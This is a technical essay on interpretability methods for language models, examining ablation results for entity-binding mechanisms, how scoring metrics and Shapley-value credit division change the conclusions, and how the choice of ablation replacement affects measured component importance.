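Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't state whether they froze or relearned the weights. They caption the scores as results for training the full model "in addition to variants, baselines and ablations", which hints at relearning. But the scores below the uniform guess are evidence against relearning, at least for one-term formulas.

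Plain freezing doesn't fit all of the numbers either. A candidate's contribution to JSS grows with the probability that the formula gives it, and deleting a term with a positive weight raises the probability of every candidate that the term doesn't point to. So with frozen positive weights, a formula with both the lexical and the reflexive term can't score higher than the sum of the two terms' separate scores. The exception is when both terms point to the same entity, which happens for one combination of indices in twenty and so could raise the average by at most 0.05. In qwen's music task with a first target, the two terms together score 0.62, while the lexical term alone scores 0.16 and the reflexive term alone 0.35, for a sum of 0.51.

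The most likely explanation is that Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored a lone lexical or reflexive term as a distribution with nearly all of its probability on one entity. They did the same for the older view that networks retrieve entities by position only. But training that got stuck at a poor solution could have had the same effect, and the published description doesn't show which happened. Their code is public, so someone could find out by rerunning the deletions both ways.

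The table limits what relearning could change. A relearned reflexive or lexical term would do at least as well as both the uniform guess and its printed score. It would do no better than the formula with both terms, apart from small differences between training and test data. These limits put the joint excess between −0.02 and 0.16 for position and the reflexive mechanism with a third target, and between −0.01 and 0.11 for position and the lexical mechanism with a first target. In both cases, the true value could be close to zero.

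They probably are, if a mechanism that adds almost nothing when position is present also adds little when position is absent. But a joint removal is supposed to test exactly that assumption, so the double removals don't settle whether one mechanism backs up the other in any pair that includes position. The single drops are more reliable because formulas with two terms all score well above the uniform guess.

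### How the choice of score changes the ranking

For a first target in gemma's music task, the positional drop exceeds the reflexive drop by only 0.02, which is close to a tie given the width of the confidence intervals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report two versions of the KL divergence, which show wider gaps in opposite directions.

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The average can give more weight to the answers the network favours or to those the formula favours. In the table, high JSS and low KL divergence are good.

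| Score, first target | Full | Without positional | Without reflexive | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSS | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.69 | Positional |
| KL, weighted by the network | 0.22 | 1.75 | 2.14 | Reflexive |
| KL, weighted by the formula | 0.31 | 4.51 | 2.10 | Positional |

Removing each term causes a different kind of error. Without the reflexive term, the formula gives very little probability to an entity that the network still names often, so the network-weighted divergence rises steeply. Without the positional term, the formula can't concentrate probability around the right position and spreads some of it over entities that the network almost never names. This error accounts for most of the formula-weighted divergence. JSS compares each distribution with the average of the two, which caps the effect of any single large error, and its result falls near the middle.

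The choice of score depends on what the explanation is for, and neither mechanism is more important independently of that purpose. If the aim is to cover every answer the network commonly gives, the network-weighted divergence is the most relevant score, and the reflexive mechanism matters more here. Position matters more if the main aim is to avoid predicting answers that never occur.

The reversal appears in more than one column. With a third target, position and the lexical mechanism are almost level on the network-weighted divergence in gemma's music task (1.71 without position, 1.76 without the lexical term), and the lexical mechanism is clearly ahead on the sports task (1.49 against 1.99). In qwen with a first target, however, position is well ahead of the reflexive mechanism on every score, so that ranking is much safer than the one for gemma.

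The joint excess is just as sensitive to the choice of score. With the uniform guess as the worst permitted result, position and the reflexive mechanism have a joint excess of −0.96 on the network-weighted divergence and +1.27 on the formula-weighted one, again for a first target in gemma's music task. The negative value suggests that the mechanisms depend on each other, and the positive value suggests that they can replace each other.

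Weights trained for JSS may not be good ones for either version of KL. Deleting the lexical term for a first target even improves the formula-weighted divergence slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30, but this does not show that the lexical mechanism harms the network.

JSS values are also easy to misread as the share of answers a formula gets right. In their slides, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report 95% agreement for the full formula and 44% for the position-only view, but both figures are average JSS values. A uniform guess would score 50% on the same scale, although it would match the network's top answer only one time in twenty.

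### Averages over the list

Position alone scores 0.84 for a second target, compared with 0.96 for the full formula. But in the interchange interventions, the positional mechanism accounts for only about 20% of gemma's replies in the middle of the list. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

The count of replies leaves out near misses, whereas predicting them raises the bell curve's JSS. A uniform guess also already scores 0.57. Position alone, at 0.84, covers about 69% of the distance from the uniform guess to the full formula. That is still a large share, but it suggests a less complete explanation than 0.84 does.

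The published score is also an average over the whole list, including the first and last groups, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position controls the network's behaviour almost by itself. Such an average can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, deleting position lowers the score by 0.60 when the positional signal indicates one of four groups near the ends, and by 0.20 when it indicates one of the other sixteen. Deleting the reflexive term lowers it by 0.05 near the ends and 0.31 elsewhere. The average drops are 0.28 and 0.26, the same as the real drops for a first target. Position would rank first overall, even though the reflexive mechanism mattered more in sixteen of the twenty groups.

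Gur-Arieh and colleagues report only the average drops, so the real drops for each position might not look like this. But their interventions show the lexical and reflexive mechanisms taking over in the middle, so the imagined case is fairly realistic. Separate drops for the ends and the middle would help explain why models lose track of items in the middle of long lists better than the overall figure does.

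List length also affects the average. A longer list has a larger share of middle groups, and position becomes less effective in those groups as the list grows. With the same network and task, a deletion study using lists of five groups would therefore probably have given position a bigger lead.

### Conflicting and ordinary prompts

All of these scores come from prompts built so that the three mechanisms' signals point to three different entities. The signals compete for the same probability, and deleting one term removes the formula's only support for that term's entity. On an ordinary prompt, all three signals point to the right answer, so two still support it after a single deletion.

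A calculation with invented weights shows how much this matters. Suppose the positional, lexical and reflexive terms add 4, 3 and 3 to the correct entity's score, and the other nineteen entities score 0. The softmax then gives the correct entity a probability of 99.9%. Deleting the lexical term lowers the score from 10 to 7 and the probability to 98.3%, a drop of less than two points. Deleting the reflexive term instead has the same effect. Deleting both lowers the probability to 74.2%, a drop of almost 26 points. The joint excess is about +22 points, the pattern expected from mechanisms that can compensate for each other's removal.

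On the conflict prompts, the lexical and reflexive terms had a joint excess of about zero. So the same kind of formula can make two mechanisms look independent when they favour different answers and look like substitutes when they favour the same one. Both results are correct, but a large drop has a different meaning in each case. Under conflict, it means that a signal determines the answer in a good share of the cases where other signals oppose it, while under agreement it would mean that the network can't get the answer without that signal.

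Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran an experiment that is somewhat closer to ordinary prompts. They expected the network to overwhelmingly follow two signals that agree, because the signals' effects on the logits seemed to add. To check, they ran gemma-2-2b-it on the music task with two signals pointing to the same entity and the third left free. They aligned position with the reflexive mechanism for a first target and with the lexical mechanism for a third target. In both cases the network consistently answered with the entity both signals pointed to. They plot this result but give no numbers in the text.

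The result fits the idea that a weak positional signal can still make a difference when another signal supports it. It also helps explain how the network's accuracy on ordinary lists stays above 98% even where position alone is unreliable. But this wasn't a removal experiment, so although it shows that the two signals are enough to determine the answer when they agree, it doesn't show whether either would be enough alone. We would need to know that before calling one a backup for the other.

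The tests with absent entities provide a little evidence on that point. When the lexical or reflexive signal had nothing to point to, gemma fell back on its blurry positional signal. Position is at best a partial backup, though, because it works poorly when the answer is in the middle of the list.

In some ordinary text, mechanisms do favour different answers. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, study how models choose pronouns, a task at which models largely fail when the people in a text use different ones. They test for three mechanisms: group entity binding, recency bias and stereotypical bias. In a text with several people, the most recent or stereotypical pronoun can easily differ from the one that belongs to the person being referred to. For a task like that, removing mechanisms on inputs where they conflict is close to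 testing them on ordinary text. When a model looks up an entry in a list, the signals normally agree, so the drops from single removals in the binding study probably overstate how much the network would lose without any one mechanism.

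## Dividing credit among the mechanisms

The three terms of the binding formula can be present or absent in eight combinations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues published a score for each, if the uniform guess counts as the formula with no terms. The scores cover every possible removal, but researchers have to average over the combinations to get a single number for each mechanism's share of the credit.

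### First in, last in and in between

Let v(S) be the score when only the mechanisms in the set S are present, where N is the full set and ∅ is the empty set. If we add mechanisms one at a time, how much each one adds to the score depends on which mechanisms are already present.

If a mechanism is added last, its gain is v(N) minus the score without it, which is the single drop. If it is added first, its gain is its score alone minus v(∅). For a first target in gemma's music task, the positional term gains 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28 when added last and 0.69 − 0.44 = 0.25 when added first.

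Neither kind of gain divides the credit properly, because neither adds up to the full formula's gain of 0.51 over the uniform guess. The three last-in gains sum to 0.55, and the three first-in gains sum to only 0.04.

The Shapley value averages a mechanism's gain over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain mechanism i, n is the number of mechanisms, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three mechanisms have six orders. The positional term P comes first in two of them, last in two, second after the lexical term L in one, and second after the reflexive term R in one. Its value is therefore

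φ_P = ⅓[v(P) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(PL) − v(L)] + ⅙[v(PR) − v(R)] + ⅓[v(PLR) − v(LR)]

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- The values sum to v(N) − v(∅) (efficiency).
- Two mechanisms that always make the same difference get the same value (symmetry).
- A mechanism that never changes the score gets zero (null player).
- If the score is the sum of two other scores, each mechanism's value is the sum of its values for those two (additivity).

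*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applies the method to a network's neurons and connections, and compares the rule to splitting an office energy bill according to how much each person uses. Additivity lets researchers calculate values for separate prompts and then average them. A small single drop isn't enough to make a term a null player. The lexical term's single drop is just 0.01 for a first target, but it isn't a null player because it changes the score a good deal when other terms are missing.

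*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) applied the three-player formula inside individual attention heads. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where it attends, then copies values from those positions. The study took each of these three channels from either a clean or a corrupted prompt, which gives eight combinations, and measured how far the head's output pointed towards the right answer. On the IOI task, most of the name movers' effect came from their queries. For the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, most of it came from their keys. The empty set here is a head that takes all three channels from the corrupted prompt, so it still produces an output.

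### Shapley values for the binding formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't calculate Shapley values, but anyone can do so from their scores. The table shows the arithmetic for a first target in gemma's music task.

| Term | Gain when it joins nothing | Gain when it joins one other term | Gain when it joins both | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.25 | 0.57 (lexical), 0.39 (reflexive) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
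| Lexical | −0.32 | 0.00 (positional), 0.12 (reflexive) | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Reflexive | 0.11 | 0.25 (positional), 0.55 (lexical) | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Before rounding, the values sum to 0.51, as efficiency requires.

The lexical value is negative even though deleting the lexical term from the full formula makes the fit slightly worse. In two of the six orders the lexical term comes first, and the score falls from 0.44 for the uniform guess to 0.12. In the other four orders the term adds 0.00, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.01. The six changes total −0.50, which averages to −0.08. The negative value comes entirely from comparing the lexical term alone with a uniform guess, so it doesn't mean that the full formula would be better without the term.

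A uniform guess is the natural choice for the empty set in this formula, because with no terms every candidate answer has a score of 0 and the softmax gives them all the same probability. But game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero. A JSS of zero for the empty set would give a lexical value of +0.06, a positional value of 0.48 and a reflexive value of 0.40. The lexical value turns negative once the empty set's JSS exceeds 0.19.

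Changing the score of the empty set moves all three values by the same amount, a third of the change. This can't affect the ranking of the mechanisms or the gaps between them, but it can affect signs and percentages. The lexical term's share of the total is −16% when the empty set is given the uniform guess's score and +7% when it is given zero. Anyone who reports such percentages should therefore also report how the empty set was scored.

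The score for the lexical mechanism alone is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section, so the last figure in each cell below again treats the uniform guess's score as the lowest possible.

| Target | Positional: single drop / Shapley / with floor | Lexical: single drop / Shapley / with floor | Reflexive: single drop / Shapley / with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 / 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.01 / −0.08 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.20 |
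| Second | 0.28 / 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.05 / −0.03 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Third | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.02 / −0.06 / 0.04 |

With the floor, every negative value disappears, and the positional values fall to about the size of the drops from removing a single mechanism. Some of the credit for position therefore came from repairing a bad formula. For example, adding the positional term to the lexical term alone for a first target improves the fit by 0.57, but 0.32 of that only brings the fit back up to the level of a uniform guess.

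For each target, the single drops and both versions of the Shapley value rank the mechanisms in the same order. For a first target, however, position leads the reflexive mechanism by only 0.02 on single drops but by 0.08 on Shapley values. About 0.07 of that 0.08 comes from how well each mechanism scores alone (0.69 for position and 0.55 for the reflexive mechanism). If relearning raised the lone reflexive score to 0.67, about the most it could reach, the lead would shrink back to 0.02. The larger Shapley lead therefore doesn't settle which matters more, because it depends mostly on the scores for mechanisms alone, which are the least trustworthy in the table.

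### Interactions between two and three mechanisms

Instead of giving each mechanism a share, one can split the score into a part for every set of mechanisms. This is the Möbius transform:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S), summed over all subsets S of T

For one mechanism, m is the first-in gain. For a pair, it is whatever the two achieve together beyond their separate gains:

m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

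For three, it is what remains after subtracting the single and pair parts:

m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

Adding m over all subsets of a set gives back that set's score, so the transform loses no information. Game theorists call the values of m Harsanyi dividends. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the mechanisms in its set, so a mechanism gets all of its own dividend, half the dividend of each pair it belongs to and a third of the dividend of each triple it belongs to.

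For a first target in gemma's music task, the dividends are as follows.

| Set | Dividend from the published scores | With the uniform guess as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lexical | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reflexive | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Positional and lexical | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Positional and reflexive | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Lexical and reflexive | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| All three | −0.43 | −0.11 |
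| Total | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A positive pair dividend means that two mechanisms achieve more together than their separate gains would suggest, and a negative one means that they overlap. The joint excess has the opposite sign because it measures losses. In a system of only two mechanisms, it is simply −m(AB). With a third mechanism C, it becomes

joint excess of A and B = −[ m(AB) + m(ABC) ]

The extra term appears because the joint excess is measured from the full formula, where C is present, while m(AB) is measured from the empty one. For position and the reflexive mechanism, the joint excess is −(0.14 − 0.43) = 0.29, the value in the previous section. So on the published scores, the two mechanisms reinforce each other when the lexical term is absent and overlap when it is present. Someone who reported only one of these numbers would describe the mechanisms as either working together or backing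 each other up, depending on which number they chose.

The lexical and reflexive terms have a joint excess of almost zero because two large interactions, −0.44 and 0.43, cancel. With the floor, the interactions that cancel are 0.12 and −0.11. The two terms seem to interact when position is missing but not when it is present. This pattern again depends on the lone-term scores, so the safest conclusion is that a joint excess near zero doesn't rule out interactions.

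### The cost of a full table, and a method from neuroscience

Each mechanism can be present or absent, so n mechanisms have 2ⁿ combinations. Testing every combination would take 8 runs for three mechanisms, 1,024 for ten, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats the parts of a nervous system as players in a game and the system's performance after lesions as the score. They tried it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and on data from experiments in which researchers cooled parts of cats' brains to switch them off temporarily.

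Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, extended the method to real lesions of neurons and to gene knockouts. Biologists can rarely test every combination, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model on the experiments they had and used it to predict the rest. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, they had results for 31 of the 256 combinations. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variance in results held out from training, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking.

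One neuron pair, ASH, had a negative Shapley value, which means the worms found the chemicals more successfully without it, on average. This value is easier to believe than the negative value for the lexical mechanism in the binding model, because separate experiments had shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

Their study of yeast shows what a single number can hide. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 21 of the 32 combinations of five genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet light. They predicted the other 11, calculated the full set of interactions and kept only the largest:

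survival ≈ RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1)

Each gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is knocked out, so the numbers in the formula are dividends. RAD18 appears in every term, so knocking it out alone reduces the predicted survival to zero. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its genes, which gives RAD18 only about 43% of the credit because every term also includes other genes. This is a reasonable way to split the credit, but a biologist who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the cell needs RAD18 to survive, which is clear from the formula.

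For larger systems, researchers usually sample orders instead of running every combination. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) uses 1,000 random orders for each brain region and finds that 10,000 give practically the same values. Adding ten mechanisms one at a time in a single order takes only ten runs after the initial run with none. Sampling gives good averages, but it can easily miss a rare combination in which a mechanism matters a lot. Lesion researchers still use the method on people, as in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025), which divides the brain into 150 areas plus one region for everything else.

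### All combinations of ten heads

Neural networks are much easier to lesion than brains, and researchers can test every combination of removals in a small group of components. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did this for ten of the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses on the IOI task. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over 30 other sentences, and measured performance by the logit difference. They ran all 1,024 combinations on each of five samples of 30 prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

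One argument is that no single interaction score can separate redundancy, where components replace each other, from synergy, where components work only together. The proof uses a system with three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so every single and pair dividend is zero and the whole effect lies in the triple dividend, which is +½ or −½. Some published pair scores leave out triples and are zero for every pair. Others spread part of the triple effect over the pairs, so each pair scores +¼ or −¼. Neither kind of score shows that the inputs matter only as a trio.

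This proof is narrower than the slogan. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure in one kind of system, not a universal impossibility, and that system contains no redundancy that a score could confuse with synergy. The binding scores illustrate the broader point more directly. The interaction between position and the reflexive mechanism is +0.14 without the lexical term and −0.29 with it. These average about −0.08, which would look like a weak overlap. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about the paths that signals take through a network. With k paths, each path has 2^(k−1) measurable effects, one for every combination of the others, and its Shapley value is the mean of these effects. A mean near zero can come from a path that has no effect in any combination or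 from one whose large effects cancel out.

Aghilar and colleagues report a range instead of a mean. For each head, they calculate the gain from restoring it with each of the 512 combinations of the other nine. The head's redundancy is its gain when restored alone minus its smallest gain, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain when restored alone. The table shows four of the ten heads, where 10.0 means head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero.

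| Head | Role | Gain when restored alone | Largest gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 1.82 | 1.35 |

Aghilar and colleagues' main finding is that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 show almost no effect when tested one at a time but matter in combination with others. This is true of their test, which measures a first-in gain by restoring one head while the other nine stay removed. The usual test, which removes one head and leaves the rest intact, could give a very different result. A name mover needs the S-inhibition heads to steer it to the right name, so it would be surprising if it did much good without them. Their tables of heads don't list the drops from removing single heads, although the 1,024 runs contain them, so it isn't clear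 that an ordinary removal study would have missed these heads. The synergy figures also don't isolate the effects of pairs, because they come from the best of 512 combinations, which can involve any number of other heads.

Aghilar and colleagues' interpretation of head 9.6 has a similar problem. Restoring this head lowers the logit difference by 1.21 in its worst combination, which they take as a sign that it is a backup. But a backup should be unusually helpful when other heads are missing, and the largest gain from restoring this one is only 0.19. Their own table lists it as a regular name mover.

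Each pair of heads has two scores, its largest positive interaction (synergy) and its largest negative interaction (redundancy) over all combinations of the other eight heads, so one pair can show both. The clearest synergy is between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, at 0.383 on average against a redundancy of 0.003. The clearest redundancy is between the induction head and the duplicate-token head, at 0.226 with no synergy. This redundancy makes sense because both heads help detect that a name has occurred before.

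Other pair results are harder to trust. Aghilar and colleagues report that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but synergy exceeds redundancy in their averages for both the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). They also give the most synergistic pair a net score of 0.193, even though the average for its type of pair is about twice that. The broad contrast between the induction head's partners is plausible, but the exact sizes need checking.

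They then extended the analysis to 26 heads, which have about 67 million combinations. In the same network, the gain of head 8.6 alone fell from 0.47 to 0.02 because the empty set now lacked 16 more heads. First-in gains and Shapley values therefore depend on which components the researchers include.

### Stopping at pairs

The number of interactions grows so quickly that many researchers would like to ignore all those above pairs. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, makes a case for doing so. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 4,096 subsets but only 66 pairs. He therefore shortens the Shapley value to a head's own dividend plus half of its pair dividends:

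φ_i ≈ m(i) + ½ Σ m(ij)

Pairs have a weight of one half in the full formula too, so the approximation is exact if the dividends of all larger groups are zero. Bouchaffra argues that it captures the main contributions whenever interactions within larger groups are weak or mostly redundant.

Weak and redundant are different conditions, though, because a redundant triple can have a large dividend. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, for example, Bouchaffra himself reports pair dividends of about 5.4 to 6.2 and a triple dividend of about −5.4. Triples have a weight of a third and pairs a half, but each head belongs to 55 triples and only 11 pairs. If the other triples have dividends anywhere near as large, the approximation omits more than it keeps.

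Bouchaffra also bases his score on where heads attend, not on what happens after a removal. He derives it from a theory that treats heads as agents minimising their free energy, and in practice it is the joint entropy of the positions to which the heads attend most, calculated over 500 maths problems. Entropy measures how varied the heads' attention patterns are, so a head could score highly without affecting the network's answers.

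The numbers have two further problems. Under his own Möbius formula, a pair's dividend is the joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which is negative when the heads share information. He reverses the sign for pairs but not for single heads, so overlap with other heads raises a head's score instead of lowering it. Also, in the first layer of BERT, an older Google model, almost every pair dividend is 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. The measure takes exactly this value if each of the 500 problems gives each head a different attention pattern, so the apparent redundancy may mostly reflect his use of 500 different texts.

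Bouchaffra found that the shortened score helps to choose which heads to delete. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. These results suggest that the score is somewhat useful, but they don't show that pairs are enough, because he didn't compare it with the full Shapley value or with a score that leaves out pairs.

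Ignoring the triple dividend in the binding formula would change the Shapley values for a first target from 0.34, −0.08 and 0.26 to 0.48, 0.06 and 0.40. They would sum to 0.94, nearly twice the true total. The ranking would stay the same, but only because all three mechanisms share the formula's single triple dividend equally. With four or more mechanisms, each belongs to a different set of triples, so ignoring the triple dividends can change the ranking.

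Researchers can also go beyond pairs without filling in the full table. Removing each head, pair and triple in turn from a group of ten heads takes 175 runs, about a sixth of the full number. If the drops from removing single heads and pairs predict the drops from removing triples well, researchers have decent evidence that they can stop at triples for that group.

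## Removing a component from the network and choosing its replacement

The binding formula still makes predictions after a term is deleted, but a network component can't simply be deleted. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so anyone who removes a component has to replace its output with something else. The drop they measure then depends on both the lost output and the replacement, and the replacement can easily account for most of it.

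### What to write in place of the output

Researchers mostly use five replacements.

| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | Its average output over many inputs | How much does the network depend on the way this output varies between inputs? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random | What happens if this output belongs to the wrong input? |
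| Counterfactual | Its output on a paired prompt that differs in one chosen respect | How much does the network depend on that one difference? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the network do without information about the input from this component? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the contrast between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. For example, every IOI prompt calls for a name, so some heads may add a constant signal that the next word should be a name. Only zero ablation removes this signal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore recommends zero ablation for studies that include why the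 network predicts a name at all, and mean ablation for studies of only how it picks the right one.

Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define the replacement as

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact network's prediction for input X, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a. The loss L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages this loss over the task's inputs. Li and Janson initially set a to the component's mean output, then adjust it by gradient descent.

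No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. Zero and the mean are both among the constants searched to find a*. Resampling uses many constants in turn, and the average of their losses can't be lower than the smallest one. This guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement comes from a prompt that shares most of its words with the original and so may still carry useful information.

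The guarantee holds only for the chosen task. If every prompt in a dataset had the same answer, the best constant could supply that answer, and a component that normally produced it would look useless.

### How a replacement inflates a drop

Suppose a head outputs 10 on four prompts out of five and 15 on the fifth. Suppose also that the logit difference falls by 0.1 for every unit between the replacement and the head's normal output. The average drops are then:

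| Ablation | Replacement | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 11 | 0.16 |
| Resample | 10 or 15 | 0.16 |
| Zero | 0 | 1.10 |

This head's output gives later layers only one piece of information, whether the prompt is of the common or the rare kind, and losing it accounts for 0.10 of the zero-ablation drop. The other 1.00 arises because later layers receive a value far outside the usual range of 10 to 15. If another head carried equally useful information but its output varied around zero, zero ablation would make it look far less important than this one.

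Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the network treat the prompt as a different one, or puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. They compared ablation methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for attention heads and for MLP blocks, which process each token separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. If optimal ablation captures the deletion effect, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of the loss from zero-ablating a typical component on this task.

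The method also affects which components look most important. Component rankings from zero ablation correlated at 0.590 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since counterfactual ablation with well-matched prompt pairs should also keep spoofing low. This is reasonable evidence, but two methods can agree without either ranking being correct.

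Even a value from a real input can put the network in an unnatural state, because the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three popular kinds of intervention and found that all three pushed the network's internal vectors away from their natural distribution. This happened even with simple methods that produced the intended behaviour with high accuracy, so a sensible answer after an intervention doesn't show that the replacement was harmless.

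### When the choice changes the result

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the network's performance survives. Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with mean values, treating the same head separately at different tokens, and reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit with small changes to this method. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every token position. Scores were higher when they cut connections between heads instead of replacing whole heads, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis.

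Resampling and zero ablation can disagree about whether a component matters. One example is a toy transformer whose correct circuit is known because a compiler called Tracr built it from a short program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of the same length. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information and makes the program fail, which shows that the connection is needed.

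Earlier researchers had searched for this circuit with resampling but compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the comparison, all three search methods they tested found the circuit perfectly.

Later results suggest that the choice of replacement often matters less than this when researchers remove a limited set of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) removed circuits from five models of up to about 4 billion parameters and measured accuracy on six tasks. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on school maths problems fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. The difference between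 these drops was smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter unusually much in GPT-2. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, removed the units that respond most to grammatical errors in seven models. The performance drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where average activations often differ from zero. Li and Janson's comparison and the rescoring of the IOI circuit both used GPT-2 small. If average activations in GPT-2 small also often differ from zero, the choice probably matters less in newer models than this literature suggests.

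Zero, mean and resample ablation can give similar results when researchers replace a few components but different results when they replace nearly all of them. *Through the Looking Glass* first removed the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the three methods' results were within seven points of one another. It then kept only those components and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Setting the rest of the network to zero also removes the components that suppress the prediction, which can raise its logit above its value in the intact network, so the higher survival rate isn't evidence of a better circuit.

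A circuit also tends to score better when researchers use the same replacement to find it and to test it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored all circuits with counterfactual ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, one search method had an error of 0.03 when it also used counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In a small Qwen model, the errors were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do best because the search then resembled the test, so this result is only weak evidence against optimal ablation.

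Switching the replacement can also change which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some gradient-based methods do well with counterfactual values but much worse with zeros.

### Corrupting a component or restoring it

Researchers can use a pair of prompts in two ways. In noising, they run the network on the clean prompt and replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the restoration test from the first section, they run the network on the corrupted prompt and restore one component's clean output.

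*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses denoising to find heads that recognise relations between words. Its clean prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then gives "clean", so the network should continue with "dirty". The corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which removes the pattern of opposites. The study inserts a head's average output from clean runs into the corrupted run and measures how much the probability of "dirty" rises.

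*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. It recommends zero ablation when no suitable prompt pair is available.

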